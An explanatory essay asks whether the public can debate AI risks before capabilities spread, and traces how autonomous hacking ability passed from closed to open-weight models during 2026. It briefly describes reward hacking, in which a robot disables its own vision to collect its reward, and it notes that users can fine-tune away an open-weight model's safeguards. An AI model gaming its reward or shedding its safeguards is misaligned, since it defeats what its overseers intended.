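# Can the public usefully debate the risks of advanced AI before the technology is widespread?

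## The timing problem in public debates about technology

Societies argue about new technologies before anyone outside a laboratory has used them, while their use is spreading, or once they are part of daily life. Early on, people can only guess at what a technology will do. They know much more later, but by then firms, customers and sometimes whole industries depend on the technology in its existing form. This old difficulty now raises the question of whether the public can usefully debate the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) before it is widespread.

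Whether the public can debate AI before it is widespread depends on which ability is being debated. In July 2026 OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, reported more than 1 billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). A debate about whether ordinary people should have chatbots would come years too late. But AI systems keep gaining abilities, and each new one, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network without human help, appears first in a few laboratories. The public may still have time to debate that ability before it spreads, though perhaps only some months.

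The breadth of the term "AI" is another reason to ask about particular abilities instead. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and synthetic biology as loosely bounded collections of methods and aims, each grouped under one name. It warns that debates at that level tend to polarise or become quarrels over definitions, and that the resulting rules cover harmless activities and miss dangerous ones.

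### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge gave the timing problem its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He began from two conditions for avoiding a technology's harmful effects (Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). People must know that the technology has or will have these effects, and they must be able to change it. The two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, a technology is easy to change but its effects are unknown. Collingridge wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

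The early half of this Collingridge dilemma is the information problem. Many effects of a technology depend on how people use it, so nobody can observe them until people have started using it. The later half is the power problem. By then the technology is hard to change because of entrenchment, meaning that investments, habits and interests have grown around it. Croy explains that other technologies also adapt to it, so changing it means changing many others.

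Collingridge's own example was the motor car, which he said was still easy to change in 1908. A House of Lords debate that July gives some idea of what informed people then worried about (Hansard 1908, the official record of the British Parliament). Lord Willoughby opened the debate and complained mainly about dust, which spoiled market gardeners' produce and bothered cottagers on Sunday afternoons. He counted 932 accidents and 215 deaths in newspaper reports from 1907. He also regretted the effect on horse-breeding, and proposed banning drivers from using the horn so that they would have to slow down at corners. Lord Montagu, a keen motorist, answered that Britain had roughly 60,000 cars and only about fifty dusty days a year.

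Neither man mentioned air pollution from exhausts or the depletion of oil, two later problems that Croy lists when he retells the example. Their debate had some value, since speed and accidents were real dangers and remained so. But it could not address harms that would arise only once there were many millions of cars.

The same debate suggests that even a new technology is only relatively easy to change. There were 60,000 cars at the time, and they were already becoming entrenched. Lord Willoughby thought that motorists had "every possible social and financial influence behind them", and Lord Montagu warned that drastic legislation would hurt many workers and a large amount of capital.

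Leaded petrol is a plainer case of the power problem. American companies brought it to market in the 1920s because a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, describe a one-day hearing in 1925 at which many experts warned of the danger to health. One of them, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson, predicted that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government recognised the danger. The United States chose lead even though an alcohol additive would have worked equally well, and it and then Europe phased lead out only fifty to seventy years later. By the 1970s almost all petrol in the world contained lead, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's press release *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021). Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol, stopped in July 2021.

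This history only partly fits the dilemma, which assumes that people know little about a technology's risks early on. Henderson already knew enough in 1925 to see the danger. The companies had little evidence that the additive was safe, and they sold it as "ethyl" because the word "lead" might alarm buyers. When the government's Bureau of Mines studied the question with industry money, it had to submit its drafts to the manufacturer for approval. A small number of experts knew enough to justify caution, but they did not prevail.

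Collingridge did not think the dilemma was insoluble. Liebert and Schmidt (2010) point out in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* that he criticised it and proposed ways of keeping a technology controllable, chiefly by preferring decisions that people can easily correct. They also remark that he was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean, which is a serious gap when the technology is AI.

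Later writers have weakened the dilemma further. Croy objects that knowledge comes by degrees. Nobody in 1908 could forecast what the car would do to the air, but a forecaster in 1990 could say a good deal about the electric car because it resembled a familiar technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks* similarly argues that knowledge and control vary separately from case to case. Nuclear power stations can fail in ways that cannot be fully analysed in advance. But there are few of them, competent organisations run them, and hardly anyone disputes the need for strict rules, so regulators have had firm control from the start. The article counts this as a success, though it acknowledges that others disagree. Chlorofluorocarbons, the industrial chemicals that damage the ozone layer, were harder to control because they were already in large-scale use by the 1970s, when scientists discovered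 the mechanism of harm. The article concludes that a newly discovered mechanism of harm predicts difficulty and delay better than the novelty of the technology does.

On that view, where AI falls depends partly on evidence. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) places it near the bad end, observing that many risks of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) became apparent only after wide deployment. That fairly describes chatbots, which companies released to the general public within a short time, but it may not hold for an ability that a developer looks for and measures before release.

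### Two meanings of "widespread"

How hard it is to control a technology after it spreads depends on what has spread. An AI model is stored as a large file of numbers, called parameters or "weights", which the developer adjusts by training the model on data. Anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

The developer of a closed model keeps the file containing the model's weights and lets outsiders use the model only through a service it controls, such as ChatGPT. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the file, and anyone can download it, run it and alter it. Open-weight does not mean fully open-source, as Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes; a developer can publish the weights and keep the training data secret. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. The leading ones have mostly been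 closed, and open-weight models were less than a year behind them in late 2025, according to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

"Widespread" can mean that many people use a system its developer can still alter or withdraw, or that many people hold copies that nobody can withdraw. ChatGPT has an enormous number of users, but OpenAI can still retrain the model behind it, block a type of request or switch the service off. No company or court can recall an open-weight model, even one with only ten thousand downloads. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on advanced open-weight models, explains that users can also get round the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on material they choose. The Centre for Future Generations adds that this takes little expertise or money.

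Collingridge's power problem describes the first kind of spread quite well. A government that wanted to withdraw a chatbot with a billion users would face angry customers and firms that had built their products on it. Control would be expensive and slow but possible, as it eventually was with leaded petrol, which depended on refineries continuing to make it. A downloaded model keeps working without a supplier, so once enough people have copies, governments can no longer control the model itself. They can still control what people do with it and how well everyone else can protect themselves.

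None of this puts closed models under public control. The developer can withdraw the system, but the public has to persuade the developer or get a law passed, and the developer may release its next model before either happens.

### Expert debate, mass debate and organised deliberation

"Debate" is nearly as loose a word as "widespread". Three different activities go by the name, and they have different strengths at different times.

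Expert debate takes place among researchers, engineers, officials and others with specialist knowledge. Early on, it may be the only informed debate possible because, as the Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki observes, a technology's developers may be the only people who know its potential consequences. Expert debate can also be effective. When biologists learned in the early 1970s to combine DNA from different organisms, some experts feared that modified organisms might spread catastrophically. Researchers observed a moratorium while others assessed the risk, then resumed work under stricter laboratory rules. *Social Control of Technological Risks* credits the small, close-knit group involved with keeping the discussion focused, but concedes that they may also have been lucky. Collingridge distrusted experts as judges of technology. According to Genus and Stirling, he thought they tended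 to be too optimistic, too technical and too close to the large organisations that commission their work.

Mass public debate takes place in newspapers, on social media, in campaigns and at elections. It can move governments quickly, but on information of very uneven quality. Leaded petrol is again an example. Needleman and Gee describe how workers who made the lead additive began to hallucinate and die in the autumn of 1924. Newspapers printed headlines such as "Mad gas claims third victim", and New York State banned the sale of leaded petrol. At the start of November, *The New York Times* ran the headline "No peril to public after long experiments with motor exhausts". It was based on the Bureau of Mines' animal experiments, which prominent medical critics considered too small and too short to establish anything about safety, but newspaper readers had no way to judge this.

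Organised deliberation tries to give ordinary people time and information to consider an issue. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of the population before and after its members study an issue, discuss it and question experts. A citizens' assembly is a group chosen by lot that studies an issue and agrees on recommendations. Both are slow and involve few people. Genus and Stirling cite a more serious criticism, that exercises in public engagement with science have stayed marginal while others made the important commitments elsewhere, often at an earlier stage.

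### Three tests of a useful debate

A debate of any of these kinds can educate people or relieve their feelings without changing anything. For the question of timing, a debate is useful if it passes three tests:

1. A decision is still open.
2. The participants know enough to judge it.
3. Their conclusions can reach those who decide.

In 1908 the decision was still open and the peers sat in the legislature that would make it, but they could not know about the worst of the long-term effects. Henderson knew enough in 1925, when the choice between lead and alcohol was still open, but his conclusions did not sway the people making that choice.

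Some decisions about a technology require more knowledge than others. Setting a safe limit for lead in the blood takes years of medical research, while requiring independent tests before a product goes on sale takes only good reason to think the product might do serious harm. The public can therefore usefully debate some decisions long before others about the same technology.

In an invented case, a company finds in January that its newest closed model can imitate anyone's voice and manner of speaking from a one-minute recording, well enough to fool that person's parent on the telephone. The company must decide whether to sell this ability. The decision is as open as it will ever be, but outsiders do not know about it. If the company publishes its test results, and a regulator has the authority to delay the launch and is willing to listen, a citizens' assembly that meets in February could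 pass all three tests. If the company keeps quiet, the public cannot usefully debate the decision, even at this early stage.

By June the company is selling the ability to copy voices, and twenty million people use it, some of them to defraud pensioners. Because the model is closed, the company could still require proof that a voice's owner has consented to the copy. The public can debate that rule while the decision is still open, and with much more evidence than it had before. Whether the debate is useful depends on whether the company or a legislator will act on it.

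In November another developer publishes the weights of a model that also imitates voices. It is now too late to debate whether the public should have access to voice imitation, because nobody can withdraw it. Debating whether banks may accept a customer's voice as proof of identity would be much more useful that week, because the frauds since June show what is at stake, banks can change their procedures, and a banking regulator can order them to.

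## How AI capabilities spread and why control then weakens

The hypothetical voice-copying model was only on one company's computers in January, but by November anyone could have a copy on their own. Real capabilities have spread in much the same way. The best-documented case is the ability to break into computer networks, because government testers in Britain and the United States have measured it in one model after another.

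### From one laboratory to many computers

A new capability first exists in an unreleased model. The developer's managers can delay the model, retrain it or drop it, and a government that knows about the capability can press them to do so. As in the invented case, few outsiders know at this stage that there is anything to decide.

The developer may then give a limited set of users access. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic considered the model so dangerous that it started Project Glasswing, a programme of more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Under restricted access, the developer knows who its users are and can cut off any of them.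 A government can also act through the developer. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026).

Once a closed model is on general sale, its developer no longer chooses who uses it, but can still monitor requests, block some of them or withdraw the service. Martin reports that on 8 December 2026, long after it began selling Claude, Anthropic said it would stop all customers from using the model for work on breaking encryption. Such a decision binds only the company that makes it, so a capability sold by three companies stays on the market until all three act.

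The next step is an open-weight model that can do the same thing. Its developer has the last chance to prevent this, before it uploads the weights. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai used the time for safety tests with vetted security partners. It then published the weights under the very permissive MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

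Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, tried to weaken the capability itself. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model it released that autumn. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, so removing the material eliminated about a sixth of the gain.

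After an open-weight model is uploaded, hosting sites can delete the file and cloud companies can refuse to run it, which makes the model harder to get. Neither measure affects the copies that people already have. For this reason, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the risk of misuse from such a release as persistent and irreversible. The institute is a government body that tests advanced models.

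People can download a model without being able to run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than the memory of a home graphics card. At first, most people who want to use such a model therefore have to rent computers, and the companies that own the computers can refuse to serve them. This limit weakens as smaller models improve. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year. People can then use the same capabilities on their own computers, without needing a company's permission.

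Capabilities do not always pass through these steps slowly or in order. A thief who copied the weights of a closed model would skip several steps. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service for only thirteen days before publishing the weights.

### Why leading costs more and catching up costs less

Developers have improved their models largely by training them with more computation, and each further gain tends to take several times as much computation as the one before. The best model of each year therefore costs more to train than the best of the year before. Meanwhile, researchers find methods that get the same performance from less computation, and computing itself gets cheaper. The leading companies spend these savings on training more capable models, but a company that only wants to match last year's best model can do so for less than that model cost to train.

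Followers also learn from the leader. They know that what the leader did is possible, and they can read some of the research behind it. They can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation.

Data from Epoch AI illustrate both trends. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of March 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took around 5 × 10²⁶, about 24 times as many, though Epoch AI marks its data on Grok 4 as speculative. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2025, took only a fifth as many operations as GPT-4. Yet it scored 146 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, while GPT-4 scored 126. It also came within a point of Grok 4, a model five months older, with less than a hundredth of the computation. Two models with the same score are not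 equally good at every task, and the computation estimates may be well off, but even large errors would not erase a hundredfold difference.

Suppose the first model with some dangerous ability costs $1 billion to train, and the cost of matching it falls by two-thirds every year. After three years, matching it costs about $37 million, which a medium-sized company could pay. After five, it costs about $4 million. The number of organisations a government would have to watch grows from a handful to thousands, although the ability has not changed.

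Policy can therefore have two different targets. One is the frontier, meaning whichever models are the most capable at the time. A rule for frontier models applies to a few companies with enormous computing centres, which a government can find and inspect, and it remains practicable as long as building the leading models is expensive. Its weakness is that dangerous abilities spread beyond the frontier. When ordinary models can do what only the best could do two years earlier, the rule does not cover them, even though they have the ability that prompted it.

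A fixed-capability target covers every model that can do a particular thing, such as carry out a network break-in without human help. This is closer to what people worry about, since losing its records harms a hospital whether or not the attacker used the best model in the world. But the rule gets harder to enforce every year as the price of the capability falls. A rule based on training computation would not solve this problem. If it covered every model trained with at least as many operations as GPT-4, it would miss DeepSeek-V3.2, which is far more capable than GPT-4.

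The White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk and reportedly leaves out open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. By targeting the frontier, the framework misses the open-weight models that reach the same level some months later.

The difference affects what the public can usefully debate. The question of what leading developers must do before a release comes up with every new model, so a debate that comes too late for one model may be in time for the next. A debate about whether to limit a particular ability to a few trusted organisations has a deadline, which depends on how quickly others catch up.

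Falling costs spread helpful and harmful capabilities alike. Researchers published the encryption method RSA in the late 1970s, but ordinary people did not have computers powerful enough to use it until the early 1990s. After that, the US government could not keep strong encryption to itself. Most people now regard the outcome as a gain, because encryption mainly protects its users, but a capability that mainly helps attackers would spread in the same way.

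### How far behind open-weight models are

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. It is a rough estimate of what the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the adaptation buffer, the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. Researchers measure the lag by giving both kinds of model the same tests and finding when a closed model first did as well as the best open-weight model does now. This measures how long open-weight models took to match an earlier closed model, and they may need more or less time to match today's best one.

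In May 2026 Epoch AI found that open-weight models released since January trailed the leading models by an average of four months on its general index. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, two OpenAI models released eight months apart. The scores are uncertain. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April, scored 151.6, with a confidence interval of 148 to 159 that overlaps the interval for GPT-5.5, released the same week.

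AISI measured only cyber skills, and it did so in two ways. It first gave the models 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws in software. The full set has 96 tasks, but only these 70 allow a comparison with older models. Of the 70, 18 required a technical background but little security experience, 25 required one to three years of security experience, 19 required three to ten years, and 8 required more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words that the model reads or writes) per attempt.

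AISI found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

The second kind of test was a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from beginning to end. One range, "The Last Ones", has about twenty machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models even at release. The published lag of four to seven months therefore describes GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at the time of the tests. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models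 from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months.

The later open-weight models were also cheaper. A full-length run on the range cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28. AISI calculated these figures from advertised prices and ran the open-weight models through other suppliers, so actual costs may differ. An attacker who waits half a year for an open-weight model may get the same ability for much less.

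AISI did little to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks because there are fewer ranges. It also cannot tell whether a model that gets stuck halfway lacks hacking skill or the ability to keep to a long plan. The results cover only cyber skills, so they don't show how quickly open-weight models catch up in other fields, such as biology.

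Other measurements agree on the rough size of the lag, though not on much else:

| Who measured | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber index, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model | 6–7 months |

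On Epoch AI's figures, open-weight models are further behind in cyber skills than in general capability. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found the reverse for GLM-5.2. It judged the model's cyber skills comparable to those of a closed model from February 2026, a lag of about four months, and its overall capability comparable to that of one from December 2025, a lag of about six. There is no clear trend either, since the general lag grew slightly between Epoch AI's two measurements while the cyber lag measured by AISI shrank. Someone planning a public debate could reasonably assume a lag of about half a year, but should not expect that estimate to be accurate to the month.

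The real lag may be longer than most of these figures, because many published scores come from public benchmarks, sets of test questions that anyone can read. Open-weight models tend to be several months further behind on private benchmarks, whose questions the testers keep secret. This is probably because public questions get into the training data, or because developers train their models on similar ones. Smaller companies that attract customers through their published scores have a particular incentive to do this.

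However, part of the difference may come from the testing itself. To keep their test questions private, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies that agree not to store data, and a host with a faulty set-up can make a model look worse than it is.

### From Mythos to Kimi in eight months

In 2026, one capability went through most of these steps. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", succeeding in three of ten runs. On 30 April, AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed it in two of ten. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) remarks that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview had kept the capability within one company for only a few weeks.

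According to Epoch AI, sceptics argue that GPT-5.5 was on a par with Mythos Preview in many cyber tests and that no catastrophe followed its launch. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions. But GPT-5.5 is a closed model, so OpenAI could monitor users and block them. The lack of a catastrophe is weaker evidence of what would happen if anyone could run an equally capable model without supervision.

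Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and it did modestly better in cyber tests. On 16 July Moonshot followed with Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together, and CAISI (2026) describes it as well below the best closed models. In the 32-step test "The Last Ones", it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test on 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, while the best models did so in about half the cases.

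Kimi K3 did, however, complete "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts. Measured by first success, an open-weight developer was about three months behind Mythos Preview, although its average performance was still much worse. Which measure matters more depends on the attacker, since a criminal who can tolerate nine failures needs only one success.

One suggested reason for Kimi K3's weakness was that Moonshot had distilled closed models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* explains that Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so Claude's answers contain few examples of that skill for another developer to train on. If this was the reason, it did not hold Moonshot back for long. On 23 October the company launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.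 The weights were public by 5 November.

On 8 December AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gave test results from three new ranges with stronger security than the earlier ones. The smallest simulates a company network with up-to-date antivirus protection. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, Martin reports. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Each successful attack with Kimi cost about $42, and the model refused none of the tasks.

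*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) puts the lag between the two models' launches at about four and a half months. The lag was closer to five months when measured to the publication of the weights, which is the date that matters for control. AISI concluded that the lag had broadly held while open-weight models had become more capable. In July it had warned that its earlier results could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump of that spring, and by December one had done so.

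With ten attempts each, three successes against two is no evidence that either model is better, and the test could have missed a moderate difference between them. The networks had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI had built a route for the attacker into the first two. Neither model completed the third range, which had no known weakness, though two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had. Kimi K3.1 Pro had caught up with the closed models of June but not those of December. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach the December level in 2027.

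Faisal adds that AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards for the test and used Kimi as Moonshot supplied it. The result therefore compares the two models' capabilities. The difference in what a criminal could get from them was much larger, because Anthropic monitors requests to Mythos and blocks dangerous ones.

The decision to publish Kimi's weights was visibly open for thirteen days, from the launch on 23 October to early November. The only scores available then were Moonshot's own, as Constantin points out, and AISI's results appeared about a month after the weights. People debating the release in October would therefore have lacked independent evidence about this model, and by the time they had it, in December, the decision had already been made. They had longer to discuss the general question, because anyone following the subject had known since April that the capability existed and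 since July that open-weight models were about half a year behind.

### Entrenchment through use

Control weakens through dependence as well as copying. A developer could switch off a closed model immediately, but becomes less likely to do so as people come to depend on it.

An insurance company that starts using a chatbot to sort claims could stop in the first month and lose only the subscription fee. Two years later, it might have rewritten its software around the chatbot, retrained some of its staff and stopped replacing clerks who left. Going back would then mean hiring and training people, and customers would wait longer for their money for some months. These difficulties would come from the changes the company had made to itself and have nothing to do with the model's file.

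Companies in this position also do not want the developer to keep changing the model. According to AISI, one benefit of open-weight models is that they give users a dependable base that no provider can alter or retire. The power to correct a closed model after release is valuable to the public but a business risk to these customers. Some of them will therefore prefer open weights and help pay for releases that nobody can correct.

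Investment has a similar effect, because developers and their suppliers build computing centres expecting years of income and resist rules that threaten it. Other technologies also adapt, as Croy observed of technologies in general. By the time Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese manufacturer Huawei had announced software support for running the model on two of its computing systems, TechNode reports.

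Organised interests then enter the debate. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that after the launch of GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman publicly warned about open-weight models with cyber skills close to the best. OpenAI knows a lot about such models and also competes with them. On the other side is Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models. The Next Web reports his argument that the systems which stop one attack can stop millions more, and adds that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. A critic in the same article replies that a criminal group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both companies have relevant experience and a great deal of money at stake. A public that hears about the issue mainly from them will find it hard to tell how much of each argument reflects expertise and how much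 reflects financial interest.

The historian Thomas Hughes used the term "technological momentum" for the way large technological systems become harder to steer over time. In his view, society shapes a technology while it is young, but the system increasingly shapes society as it matures. He counted people and organisations, as well as machines, as parts of the system.

Hughes (1969) described how German chemical engineers who had learned to make ammonia under high pressure then used the same skills to make methanol, and later petrol from coal. The petrol could not compete with cheap oil, but the chemical company IG Farben had invested so much in the process that in 1933 it accepted a price guarantee from the Nazi government. An AI developer with thousands of specialists and an expensive computing centre has a similar motive to start on its next model as soon as it finishes the last one,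 whether or not the public has made up its mind about that model.

### What could be reversed, and at what cost

A technology's momentum slows a change of direction but does not rule it out. Orders for new nuclear reactors in the United States were already falling before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and public fear afterwards helped keep them near zero for decades. Most existing reactors kept running, however. Stopping the technology's growth was much easier than removing what had already been built.

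When a company restricts a closed model that people already use, the disruption depends mainly on how broad the restriction is. Anthropic's block on work to break encryption affected the few customers who did such work, while withdrawing Claude altogether would disrupt every business that relies on it. The public can therefore still win narrow changes to a service long after a general ban has become unrealistic.

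Dependence like the insurance company's is reversible with enough time. The company could hire staff gradually or move to another supplier if it had two years' notice, but it might have to stop paying claims if it had only two weeks. Governments can reduce the disruption by announcing a date early, but the harm continues during the notice period and the industry has time to lobby for a later date.

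Companies cannot recover the money they have already spent on computing centres, but much of the equipment would keep its value under a narrow rule, such as a ban on models with hacking skills, because the same chips can run models without those skills. A factory that makes a lead additive, by contrast, is worth little once lead is illegal. Companies would probably fight hard against a limit on the size of new models, because it would threaten the purpose for which they built the largest centres.

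Organised interests are probably the most lasting part of entrenchment in closed models, because deadlines and compensation schemes don't remove them. If attacks become frequent, though, these interests could face opposition from insurers, banks and hospitals, which are as well organised as the AI companies and would have their own financial reasons to demand restrictions.

A government could not recall an open-weight model at any comparable price. It could make possessing Kimi K3.1 Pro a crime, and law-abiding companies would delete their copies. But to find the rest, the police would have to search private computers, and they could do so only within their own country.

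## What can be known about AI risks before a capability spreads

Since nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, the public has the most influence over a dangerous ability while only a few developers have it. Hardly anyone else has used it at that point, so people have to judge it on indirect evidence. Theoretical arguments usually come first, sometimes years ahead. Forecasts, laboratory tests and accidents tend to follow. The strongest evidence, harm in ordinary use, comes last.

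*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, makes a theoretical argument about a risk called reward hacking. Developers train some systems by rewarding them for a result that a computer can measure, and such a system may find a way to get the reward without doing what its developers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its own vision. Anyone can follow this argument, and it gave researchers something to look for. Researchers could not use it to predict how often systems would behave like this ten years later, or whether anyone would get hurt.

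People can answer those questions once an ability has caused harm in ordinary use. After criminals have imitated voices with AI for a year, police and banks can count the victims and the losses. By then the ability has spread, which is Collingridge's information problem again, but the figures still help people judge the next ability. A bank that has lost money to fake voices has good reason to worry about fake video calls before any customer receives one.

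### Forecasts

Forecasts estimate probabilities that theory leaves open, though some of these estimates are little more than organised opinion. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts rated 24 risks anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then change their ratings. Assuming that governments and companies took no new precautions, they gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. AI systems with dangerous capabilities ranked highest, at 21.5%. The experts still put five risks above 10% when they assumed that people took practical precautions.

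In this study, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a global collapse of democracy. The 21.5% estimate doesn't show which of these the experts had in mind, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds might not be equivalent. Their confidence interval, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes uncertainty about the panel's average opinion, so the actual risk could easily lie outside it.

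It will take years to check estimates like these. Forecasts of what AI will be able to do are quicker to check, and the writer Benjamin Todd did so for the previous 18 months in October 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared his own predictions and other people's with what happened:

| Who predicted what | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
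| Todd: score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Most forecasters: share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
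| Superforecasters: combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| More than 1,000 AI researchers: AI solves a famous open maths problem | About 2054 | OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026 |

Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that whatever those executives expected within six months would take six to eighteen months would have done pretty well. For three of Todd's five formal forecasts, the outcome fell within his range, and the other two forecasts were much too low. He explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he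 often chose a figure halfway between the fast trend and the slow one.

Other checks have found forecasts to be more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. The same forecasters were fairly close on most other tests, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a survey from about six years before ChatGPT, in which 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judged their forecasts "just right" overall.

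So forecasters will not always underestimate the pace of AI progress. Todd chose which forecasts to score, and covered a period when progress was faster than it had been before 2024. Forecasters may be more consistent in being overconfident. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked people for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the right answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow that no outcome could have fallen within more than half of them. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question.

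Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, according to Todd. A forecast of when models will pass a test therefore gives the public a rough date for a debate, but only a vague idea of the harm to expect. The date may well be too late, as it would have been for a parliament that had planned a debate on AI hacking around the median forecast for 2025.

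### Laboratory tests

Tests measure a model that already exists, so they are usually better evidence than forecasts. But when a developer restricts access to a model, outsiders have to rely on the results that a few organisations publish. In June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Epoch AI collected all the public evidence it could find on the model's hacking skills, including about fifteen sets of tests.

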